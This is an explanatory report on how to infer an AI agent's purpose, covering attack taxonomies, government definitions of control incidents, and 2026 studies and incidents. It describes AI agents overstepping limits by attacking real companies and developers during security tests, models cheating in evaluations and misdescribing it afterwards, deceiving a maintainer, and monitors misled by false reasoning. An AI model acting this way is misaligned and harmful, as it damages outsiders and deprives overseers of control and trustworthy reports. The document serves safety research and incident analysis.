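MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a widely used catalogue of how intruders behave in computer systems, called ATT&CK (Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge). A tactic is the adversary's aim at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a network, finding out what is on it or taking data out. This aim is broader than that of a single command but narrower than the overall task, and it is at this level that the readings of the deleted test differ. A technique is a means to the aim, and some techniques appear under several tactics. For example, an intruder may use a real employee's account to get in, to stay in or to avoid notice, so an analyst who knows the technique may still have to work out the tactic.

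ATT&CK has a technique for listing the files on a server, under a tactic named Discovery, which covers learning about a system before deciding what to do next. An administrator who wants to archive old logs runs the same command, so an analyst who labels the command "Discovery" has assumed that an intruder ran it.

That assumption is reasonable when ATT&CK is used to describe known intrusions or plan defences, as it normally is. For example, MITRE (2022) matched security controls to the techniques they might disrupt, and treated the expected effects on the adversary as hypotheses to test. But ATT&CK has no category for maintenance, so a match cannot establish that there is an adversary. In an invented example, one session in 1,000 belongs to an intruder, and intruders list files in 90% of their sessions while administrators do so in 60%. Seeing a file listing then raises the probability of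 an intruder only from 0.1% to 0.15%.

### ATLAS and attacks on AI systems

MITRE's companion catalogue, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), applies the same division to attacks on AI systems. In *How to evaluate intent without using LLMs recursively*, the blogger greenabstracts proposes matching an agent's actions to ATLAS techniques and flagging the matches, to find out whether the agent is doing what its owner wants or what an attacker wants.

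The post's main example is a technique called AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which an attacker gets an agent to misuse tools it already has. Agents invoke tools at nearly every step, so an observer cannot distinguish this technique from ordinary work by the tool call alone. The observer would also have to find out what prompted the call, such as an instruction hidden in a web page. If the agent had overstepped its task without outside influence, there would be no attacker.

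For ordinary failures, greenabstracts suggests a separate catalogue of faults, with entries such as "Data and Type Mismatch" and "Weak Error Handling and Logging". These are causes of failure, not purposes. An action could match entries in both catalogues, and the matches would not show whether it was an attack or a fault.

### Control incidents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* on 16 October 2026. It addresses the case of an agent that oversteps without an attacker's involvement. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, so the document's "SI agents" are AI agents.

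The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence with the elements in the table. The table quotes them in order and applies them to the invented trace.

| Element | Wording | The deleted test |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | "one or more SI agents takes significant uninstructed actions" | Nobody told the agent to delete the file, but losing one test may not be significant |
| What the actions do | "compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" | The test was a check on the agent's work |
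| Who set the limits | "imposed by the operator" | The developer wanted all tests to pass |
| What the limits are for | "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight" | The request may imply that the tests should stay in place |

An action is uninstructed unless the agent was "directed to take the action by its operator or any adversarial source". If an attacker plants instructions that the agent follows, or builds a hidden trigger into the model, the agencies count the resulting actions as instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls "uninstructed" the critical qualifier and says the question is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

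The definition thus depends on who directed an action and which limit it breached. "Intended" refers to the operator's intentions for the task, not the agent's. An agent that deletes a safeguard causes a control incident whether it acted through carelessness, through misunderstanding or to escape supervision. The agent need not have known about the limit, since limits can be implicit. The agencies advise operators to state the scope and restrictions of a task clearly, which would also make it easier to establish later what the agent could have known.

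It can be unclear whether an action was instructed. If a developer asks an agent to make all tests pass and the agent deletes a file to do so, the deletion would presumably count as uninstructed, because the developer asked only for the result. The deletion is harder to classify if the agent was following an old note left in the project by a former contributor, who was neither the operator nor an adversary.

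NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An agent can cause both at once by breaking into another organisation's system, or only a control incident by making an unauthorised payment or moving machinery without permission. The agencies define a near-miss, also without reference to the agent's purpose, as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

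In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security company's co-founder objects that the definition leaves out actions caused by planted instructions. The objection matters to an organisation whose systems an agent has damaged, because the damage is the same whoever directed the agent. The exclusion is useful for inferring purpose, because an action that follows planted instructions is better evidence of the attacker's purpose than of the agent's. But it also means investigators have to rule out planted instructions before they can classify the event.

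Slides from NIST also propose sorting incidents by cause, with one category for attacks on AI systems and another for harm from misuse or malfunction. The second category would include both harm that a person causes by misusing an agent and the same harm when an agent causes it by accident. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST may organise its future guidance similarly.

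The word "intentional" can also mislead. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, presents a 2021 list that divides AI failures into intentional ones, which attackers cause, and unintentional ones, which include "unauthorized decisions". If an agent knowingly broke a rule, the failure would therefore count as unintentional because no attacker was involved.

### Cheating in evaluations

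In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The study defines cheating as an action that is outside the scope of the task or against its rules, taken "in order to achieve a goal through a shortcut" or another route that the task should not allow. The words "in order to" make purpose part of the definition, but in practice AISI classified behaviour as cheating whenever a model left the scope of the task or broke its rules. AISI adds that the label does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive.

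The tasks were cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated environment. A language model acted as a monitor, reading the actions and reasoning in each run and marking any cheating. Five models attempted 475 runs each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), and nobody prompted them to cheat. All five did so in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

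| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. This holds only if the monitor also flagged few innocent actions, and AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce such false positives. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI attributes to differences in training.

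When asked about their conduct, the models did not consistently acknowledge that they had tried to cheat, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even models that acknowledged the action often described it as allowed. AISI accepts that some models may have misunderstood the rules.

### Rule-breaking, knowledge and aim

The word "cheating" can combine three judgements: that the action broke a rule, that the agent knew this, and that it acted for the gain. Some of these can be true of an action when others are not. The table gives five invented histories for the deleted test. In the first four, the developer had told the agent not to delete tests. In two of those four, the software had since removed this instruction from the text the model could see, to save space.

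| What happened | Broke a rule | Knew it | Did it for a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent still had the instruction and wanted a clean report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent still had the instruction but was clearing out old files | Yes | Yes | No |
| The instruction was gone, and the agent wanted a clean report | Yes | No | Yes |
| The instruction was gone, and the agent was clearing out old files | Yes | No | No |
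| There was no such instruction, and the agent wanted a clean report | No | Not applicable | Yes |

The deletion looks the same in every row, but the remedies differ. A developer could prevent the third case by keeping the instruction visible to the model, but this would not prevent the first. The legal kinds of intent described earlier similarly separate knowledge from aim.

An observer needs only the rules and a record of an action to establish that it broke a rule, but it is harder to establish that the model knew it was breaking the rule. The best evidence in the AISI study comes from runs in which a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Such evidence is often missing. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating, because it controls how much it writes before each action. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning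 gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. A model's later claim that an action was allowed may reflect what it believed at the time, or a view it formed only when asked.

Stating a rule makes it less likely that a model will break it out of ignorance. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate was 33.0% when the instructions didn't mention cheating, and 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed the prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Because the strictest instructions both explained the rule and added a penalty, the drop doesn't show how much of the earlier cheating came from ignorance. The remaining cheating is harder to explain by ignorance, although a model could still have misjudged whether a particular action was prohibited.

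A coding experiment gives better evidence that ignorance is not the whole explanation. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 60 ImpossibleBench tasks whose tests contradict the specification. The model cheated on 22 of them by writing special cases, meaning code that departs from the specification just to satisfy the faulty test. It cheated on only one when an added sentence told it not to do this, and on only six when the added sentence was "This session is recorded", which contains no information about what the rules allow. The model may therefore have been able to tell that an observer would object to the special cases, though a reminder of being watched could also make it more careful in general.

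The experiment also shows how much a model's answer depends on the question it is asked. The three Claude models that Ghosh tested cheated in 55 cases, and in all 55 the model described its special case when asked for a final report on what it had changed and why. Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of their 52 cases without being asked, but they mostly wrote no visible text, so their silence is weak evidence of concealment. AISI had asked its models whether they had done anything suspicious or had cheated, and a model can accurately describe what it did without agreeing that it was wrong. The tasks and models also differed, so the wording of the question may explain only part of the gap between the two studies.

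In a smaller pilot with Qwen3.5-4B, Ghosh found that labels based on actions alone overstated dishonesty. They marked nine runs as false claims to have finished, but in all nine the agent had openly reported editing the contradictory test. One kind of report said that the agent had "fixed a typo" in the test. That reason may have been an excuse, or it may have been an honest guess, since two tests that contradict each other cannot both be right.

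Inferring why an agent broke a rule takes evidence beyond the violation itself. For example, an agent in one of the cybersecurity exercises might search the web for a program's manual and come across a published solution. If the rules banned web searches, the agent broke a rule and benefited, but it did not search in order to find the solution. In the experiment by Kouremetis, the stricter instructions shifted cheating from web searches towards probing the test system. This change of method suggests that the models were trying to get the answer, but it is a pattern across many runs and does not establish a model's purpose in any one run.

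### Errors and self-correction

An unsanctioned action may also be an error, such as a slip, in which the agent does something other than what it was trying to do. An agent that notices a slip has a reason to undo it, so an observer might take self-correction as a sign that the action was not deliberate.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied how often agents correct themselves. They collected 1,259 traces of agents using websites and desktop programs, and identified 1,403 errors. Two language models marked the errors separately, and three researchers then checked every one, though they could see the models' labels. In one trace, an agent looking for a flight clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA". It noticed the mistake at the next step and later reopened the airline's site to continue the search. This was clearly a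 slip, because "SEA" makes sense only in the departure field.

The agents recovered from 725 of the errors, or 52%, without outside help. They recovered from 54.8% in the desktop and browser tasks of one collection and from 32.8% in a second collection of web tasks, usually within two or three steps. Agents left almost half of these errors uncorrected, so an agent's failure to correct an action is poor evidence that the action was deliberate. Correction also depends on ability. On tasks where all three models in the first collection made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of them and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%.

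Undoing an action is somewhat stronger evidence that it was a slip than leaving it in place is evidence that it was deliberate. Suppose that agents undo 52% of their errors, as in this dataset, but only 10% of their deliberate actions, an invented figure. An agent would then be about five times as likely to undo an error as a deliberate action, but less than twice as likely to leave a deliberate action in place as to leave an error in place. The real figure for deliberate actions can't be calculated from this dataset, because Duan and colleagues did not separate them from accidental errors. They define an error as an incorrect state that may lead to failure, so a deliberate shortcut with a bad result could also count.

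In 172 of the 725 cases, agents recovered without showing that they had noticed anything. Duan and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps switching between two product pages after it has all the information it needs, then picks the right product. A reversal can also serve a dishonest purpose. If the coding agent had deleted the test, run the others to get a clean report and then restored the file, it would still have had the clean report after undoing the deletion.

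An observer also cannot expect an agent to correct an action that appears to have worked. The agent looking for a flight could see that its text was in the wrong place, but the coding agent saw 41 passing tests after it deleted the file. If the coding agent had wrongly believed that the test was obsolete, it could not have learned of its mistake from that result. An observer would therefore expect no correction whether the deletion was an honest mistake or a deliberate shortcut.

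### The deleted test under each scheme

Only some of these schemes classify purpose, and most would give the deletion the same label whatever the agent's reason.

| Scheme | Basis of classification | How it applies to the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK and ATLAS | Purpose (tactic) and conduct (technique), assuming an adversary | Perhaps hiding traces or causing damage, but only if an attacker was behind it |
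| Control incident | Conduct: who directed it and which limit it breached | An incident if it was significant, uninstructed and breached the developer's limits |
| Attack, or misuse and malfunction | Cause and harm | A malfunction if it did harm and nobody had caused it deliberately |
| Intentional or unintentional failure | Whether an attacker caused it | Unintentional, even if the agent chose to break a rule |
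| Cheating | Conduct in practice, although the definition includes an aim | Cheating if deleting tests was outside the task or against its rules |
| Error and self-recovery | Consequence: the state that results | An error if the shop still needed the test |

Classifying by conduct lets an operator stop an agent that is exceeding its limits without first working out why, and it lets different organisations count the same events. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, argues for a shared record of such events that separates observed behaviour from researchers' hypotheses about what the agent intended. It adds that an agent's fluent account of its own conduct is no substitute for logs and the accounts of people affected. For the deleted test, the record would list the order of the agent's steps under observations, and "it wanted a clean report" and "it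 thought the test was obsolete" under hypotheses. An investigator who later found the shop's current discount rules could revise either hypothesis without changing the observations.

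## Intervention experiments: changing the situation to test a suspected purpose

The formal definition of intention described earlier depends on what an agent would do in other circumstances, which experimenters can test if they still have the model. If a belief or aim explains an action, changing that belief or aim should change the action, and changing something irrelevant should not. In 2026, Anthropic and AISI applied this test to agents that had attacked real computer systems during security tests, and Anthropic withdrew part of its first explanation as a result.

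### Replaying and editing a trace

A language model chooses its next action based on the text so far, but partly by chance. Experimenters therefore replay the unedited trace repeatedly from a chosen step, the resampling mentioned earlier, to see how often the model takes the original action. They then change one thing in the text, such as a tool's output, the user's instructions or the model's own reasoning, and repeat the replays. The effect of the edit is the difference in how often the action occurs. To follow the agent for several steps, they also need a simulator, often another language model, that generates plausible results for the agent's tool calls so that the agent cannot affect a real system.

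The experimenters would cut the invented trace just before step 6. The table shows three possible edits and what each explanation of the deletion predicts. "Tidying" here means removing any file labelled "legacy".

| Edit | Wanted a clean report | Thought the test was obsolete | Tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file's name no longer contains "legacy" | Deletes as often | Deletes somewhat less often | Stops deleting |
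| The test passes at step 5 | Stops deleting | Deletes less often | Deletes as often |
| A project note says the old discount rule still applies | Deletes as often | Stops deleting | Deletes as often |

Real results would be less clear-cut. Suppose the agent deletes the test in 60 of 100 unedited replays and in 25 of 100 replays with the note added. If the note never causes a deletion, about 35 of the 60 deletions depended on the belief that the rule was obsolete. The chance that the original deletion depended on that belief is then about 58%. Replays measure how often the agent tends to delete the test, so an observer can infer only what probably happened in the original run.

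Small samples can also produce differences by chance. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) samples 10 responses to each edited prompt. A behaviour with a true rate of 50% will appear between two and eight times in 98% of such samples, so only large effects are detectable. With 100 replays, the range narrows to between 40 and 60 times. Experimenters who try many edits will also find some that seem to matter by chance, especially if they choose their hypotheses and test them on the same traces. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) takes explicit measures against such circular analysis when estimating how 12 features of a situation affect unsanctioned behaviour.

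An edit is also useless if the agent never reads it. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) solves this by making the harmful action require identifiers found only in the messages explaining the situation. An agent that takes the action must therefore have opened those messages. The coding agent in the invented trace could delete the test file without opening it, so a warning inside it might have had no effect, regardless of the agent's purpose.

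### The explanation that Anthropic withdrew

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real systems, and in August it found a fourth. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's systems and find hidden information. The instructions included a statement that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were in scope. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

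In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures. It said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation, as Claude regularly wrote in its reasoning. Anthropic had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, but in a longer assessment in September it said it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

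Anthropic now blames two tendencies. The first is biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that help justify what the model is doing. This would explain how an agent came to believe that a target was simulated. The second is recklessness, which means continuing to try to solve a task even when this could cause harm. This would explain why the agent went ahead while it was uncertain whether the target was simulated. Neither explanation requires a hidden goal, and Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercises and no attempt to evade oversight. On its account, any harm to outsiders was therefore a means of completing the exercises or a side effect.

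### Clearer evidence, same actions

The most serious of these incidents involved Claude Mythos 5. The model planned to obtain its target's credentials by publishing a malicious software package in a public repository and waiting for a simulated employee to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Anthropic believes they were all scanners that security companies run on new packages. Those installations were a side effect of the plan, but Mythos 5 then used credentials leaked by one scanner to enter a real company's database.

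If the model had taken these actions because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence against that belief should have made them less frequent. Anthropic replayed the trace from action 58, when the model was exploring what it could reach, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. The researchers changed the preceding tool output, or inserted a new one, to make the environment look more real or more artificial. In further replays, they stated explicitly that a host was real, or reminded the model in a user message that only the systems named in its task were in scope.

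| Edit | Effect on Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Signs of a real system at action 67 | The share of replays in which it said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% |
| A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | It never published the package by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so |
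| Reminder of scope immediately before the next action | It stopped at once in 90% of replays |
| The same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped at once in 40% |
| No reminder | It never stopped |

At action 58, the model acted outside the exercise in roughly 74% to 89% of replays, and neither kind of evidence had a clear effect. In one replay, it wrote that the repository looked real or was "a very complete simulation" and that it was proceeding regardless.

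These results count against the July explanation, but they do not show that the model was indifferent to the truth. The model could say that a target might be real while still thinking it probably was not, and it gave up the original route once the text left no room for doubt. The behaviour fits an agent that carries on as long as it can find any reading of the evidence that makes its plan acceptable. Such an agent would be reckless if it thought the risk was substantial, and biased if it downplayed the risk.

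The reminders suggest a further influence, which Anthropic calls a momentum effect because the model's own continued activity seemed to override an instruction within a few turns. The published rates were 90% when the reminder was zero turns back, 55% at one turn, 45% at two and 40% at three. All are multiples of five, as they would be with 20 replays each. With so few replays, the drop from 55% to 40% could be chance, but the drop from 90% to 40% probably is not.

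### The same evidence out of context

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system. It showed each tool output from the incident, on its own, to separate instances of the model and asked whether the output suggested a real or a simulated system. The instances judged that 79% of the outputs suggested a real one. During the incident, the model had clearly described new evidence as a sign of a real system only three times, or for 1% of its actions. For 72% it treated the output as part of the simulation, and for 27% it did not address the question.

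Part of this gap arises because the separate instances had to answer the question, whereas the original agent was busy with its task. But excluding the actions on which the agent took no position barely narrows the gap, since it still read the evidence as real less than 2% of the time. The separate instances also had not been told that there was no internet access. An agent that trusted its instructions had good reason to interpret a single realistic output as a careful imitation, but less reason after hundreds of them. Mythos 5 never ran a systematic test after it reached the internet.

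The model's answers varied with when and how the researchers questioned it. They paused the trace at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it said they might in about 88% of answers. This fell to around 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went out. The model also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read (27%, against 13%).

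When the model conceded some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it took back the concession and claimed to be certain that nothing was real. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the probability that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%. As Anthropic points out, contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of what the model believes. They might still be sincere in a weaker sense if the model forms a new opinion each time somebody asks.

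### An agent that usually would not have stopped

Another incident shows that a single trace can be misleading. An unreleased Anthropic research model lost its assigned target when the exercise shut down the target machine after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet and used about 50,000 tokens trying to work out whether what it had found was real. It concluded that it was inside a complete replica, assumed neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets, and broke into one outside system. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

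In this trace, the model appears to stop because it realised the target was real. But when Anthropic replayed the trace from that point for up to ten actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. When Anthropic replaced the real company name with a fictitious one, the model never backed off. Evidence of a real company therefore seems to have been necessary for stopping but far from sufficient. If each stretch of ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within 100 actions 43% of the time. If the decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

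The researchers also wrote the first words of the model's reasoning for it. The model backed off every time when these words stated that the situation was real, and never when they stated that it was simulated. A neutral opening raised the rate of backing off from 5.5% to 14%, which suggests that inserting text may have some effect regardless of its content, though 14% is still far below 100%. The experiment shows only that the model acts on a conclusion placed in its reasoning, not why it so seldom concluded on its own that the situation was real.

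In a different edit, the researchers told the model that it could end the exercise without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. It then always gave up within four turns of losing its target. When replays started from the point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of them. The model was therefore attacking the neighbours to try to finish a task it had no permitted way to abandon, not for the sake of attacking them.

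This model also acknowledged its bias more readily. Separate instances judged 66% of the evidence from its debate to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had classified 31% that way during the debate. When the researchers pointed out the bias, all of its answers conceded at least part of the point, and 28% reversed its earlier conclusion and said the environment was real.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

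Claude Opus 4.7 was given an exercise with a fictional target that had almost the same name as a real company. After failing to solve the exercise as intended, the model found the real company's website, downloaded users' records and deleted an account. It never claimed that its target was simulated. When asked at various points during the attack, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it was authorised to access the system. Its most common explanation was that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers.

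This instead predicts that Opus 4.7 should behave the same when given more evidence that the site is real, but differently when given evidence that the model lacks permission. Anthropic tested both, and the table shows the share of replays in which the model acted against the real site.

| Version of the trace | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, get past a login or scan the site | Total |
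|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 47.9% | 20.8% | About 69% |
| Record showing a long-established business | 50% | 16.7% | About 67% |
| Notice on the site that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | About 23% |
| Message from the user prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version, with some action against the site in 33 replays of the unedited trace and 11 replays with the notice. Both predictions held. This is better evidence that Opus 4.7 believed it had permission than anything it wrote, because the two edits had different effects even though both added information about the same site.

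The user's message is less informative because a direct prohibition should stop an obedient agent whatever it believed before. Similarly, telling the coding agent not to delete tests would reveal little about why it deleted one. The notice on the site is a better test of the belief, though it is also partly an order.

Opus 4.7 was still careless. It questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover one. It had not checked whether it had permission, though it may have sincerely assumed that it did.

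The contrast with Mythos 5 is smaller than it first appears. Anthropic mainly gave Mythos 5 evidence that its target was real, and such evidence had no effect on Opus 4.7 either. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task, the model usually stopped too, at least if the reminder was recent. The remaining difference is that Mythos 5 justified its actions by calling the target simulated, so by its own reasoning, evidence that the target was real should have mattered.

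No one has run comparable experiments on the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its task impossible and repeatedly tried to abort it, but the abort command did not work. The model also treated outside systems as part of the exercise without ever calling them simulated.

### New runs from the beginning

A replay begins with the agent's earlier actions already in place, so it may measure reluctance to change course as much as the original choice. Anthropic therefore also built simulated exercises that models could start from the beginning. In one, the only solution was outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

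In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it appeared to treat everything as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people it met for bots or actors. It never did severe harm while stating that both were real. This fits the idea that the model needs some justification before it acts, but in these exercises the justification was true, so Anthropic cannot say how far the results apply to real systems. Anthropic also warns against relying on the absolute rates, because the program that ran the exercises actively tried to provoke bad behaviour.

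The ranking of models also depends on the situation. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models across these replications. But for a set of tasks that tested whether models would try to break out of a restricted environment, Anthropic's chart shows Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 70%, Mythos 5 at 59% and Mythos 5.1 at zero.

### AISI's incident

The second investigation began on 28 July 2026, when AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving one of its test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the institute had run seven models 122 times on simulated networks. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

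In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used several invented identities to press a real maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left for them, so the actions were not independent decisions.

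AISI attributes the actions to the agent's persistence with a hard task, its open internet access, and the lack of an instruction not to use that access in this way. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But the faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because agents behaved similarly in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI said it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

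The agent's reasoning is mixed evidence about whether it thought the developers were real people. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, from iTnews, quotes the agent as thinking it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", yet the agent appears to have concluded that the developers on the site were part of the exercise. When another user called the code malicious, the agent denied it and replaced the code with a new malicious version while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake. This is strong evidence that the agent aimed to deceive whoever was reading, but weaker evidence that it thought the reader was a real person, because it might also have deceived a character in a game.

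### Sixteen edits to a summary

In October, AISI followed this up with experiments on the same trace, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used compaction, in which an agent's software replaces a long history with a summary so that the model can continue working. They produced a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. In some replays the model continued its task for up to 50 turns with simulated tool results, and in others it answered direct questions.

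After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. As in Anthropic's experiments, a plain instruction had far more effect than evidence did.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and actions in six of the seven models they tested. The size of the gap depended on the question, and it was clear in only three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) when they asked just whether the maintainer was real. They suggest that training may influence how models answer direct questions more than how they behave during a long, difficult task. On this view, the model's knowledge that the target is real affects its answer but not its attack, so the two do not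 express a single belief.

The edited summaries may also have made attacking seem more acceptable. They combined the fact that the maintainer was real with a description of an attack already under way. To the model, it would look as though it had learned these facts earlier and decided to go ahead. An agent that had learned them at the outset might never have made the plan. AISI creates this kind of situation on purpose in a new part of a separate 297-scenario evaluation. It places models in contexts where AISI has made their earlier reasoning and actions show an intent to sabotage. Such tests measure whether a model will continue an action already under way, which may differ from whether it would start one.

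Anthropic analysed the same incident separately. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Because the models behaved differently in the same situation, the situation alone does not explain the attack. The comparison slightly favours the other models, though, since only Mythos 5 was continuing its own work.

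### Motivated reasoning or habit

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning that wrongly concludes that its approach to the task is safe and acceptable. They listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often models used them. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than any other model tested, and all of its errors favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

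If a model's mistakes all point in the same direction, they are not random, but they may come from habit rather than a motive. Anthropic notes that many of its training tasks take place in simulated environments, so its models may assume that they are in one whenever they are uncertain. To distinguish a motive from a habit, experimenters could give a model the same evidence in a task where it would gain nothing by believing that it is in a simulation. The mistake should persist if it comes from habit and disappear if it comes from motivated reasoning.

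Nobody has reported exactly this test, but some of Anthropic's results bear on it. Mythos 5 recognised the outputs as real when it had no task to complete, which is some evidence of a motive, although those instances had also not been given the instruction about internet access. When the research model was shown only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real, it left the real targets alone but always looked for simulated ones. This suggests that the goal of finishing the task influenced what it looked for.

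Another intervention is to change the training. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from partway through training and trained it further with more tasks designed to teach it to respect limits, including some that rewarded it for accepting failure. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left out early versions of such tasks when it trained the released model and now considers that a mistake. The result helps explain where the tendency comes from, but does not show whether it is a motive or a habit, since learning to give up on impossible tasks might weaken either.

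### What stated reasoning leaves out

The July claim went wrong because it treated reasoning as a report of the cause. Tests with altered inputs can show when reasoning omits something that affected the answer or emphasizes something that had little effect. In one example from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a model judged a moral dilemma one way when the prompt included a user's opinion and the other way when it did not, but its reasoning never mentioned the opinion. In another example, the reasoning treated a location as a key feature of the problem, but a test with an altered version indicated that the model did not rely on it much. These examples were chosen to show such faults, so they do not indicate how common the faults are.

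Something may also be missing from a model's written reasoning because the model did not consider it. In AISI's experiments, models that went ahead with the attack had explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues had access to the full reasoning, so these gaps were not caused by a vendor's summary. In the remaining runs, the model may never have thought about harm, or it may have done so without writing anything down. A developer who wants to know whether an agent weighed the risk cannot tell from the text which of these happened.

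False reasoning can mislead automatic monitors as well as people. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect with the research model. The monitor then flagged nothing, because the harm was hard to detect from the actions alone. Removing the reasoning is therefore a useful way to check a label, but it isn't safe as a general rule.

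Anthropic says that researchers have more experience interpreting written reasoning and follow-up answers, so it trusts them more than replays or internal evidence. But replays have an advantage in testing whether a stated belief caused an action, because they do not depend on the model's account of itself.

### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also compared what Mythos 5 wrote with its activations. One tool turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary language. It produced a signal that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model wrote that the environment was simulated. A second tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a particular word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

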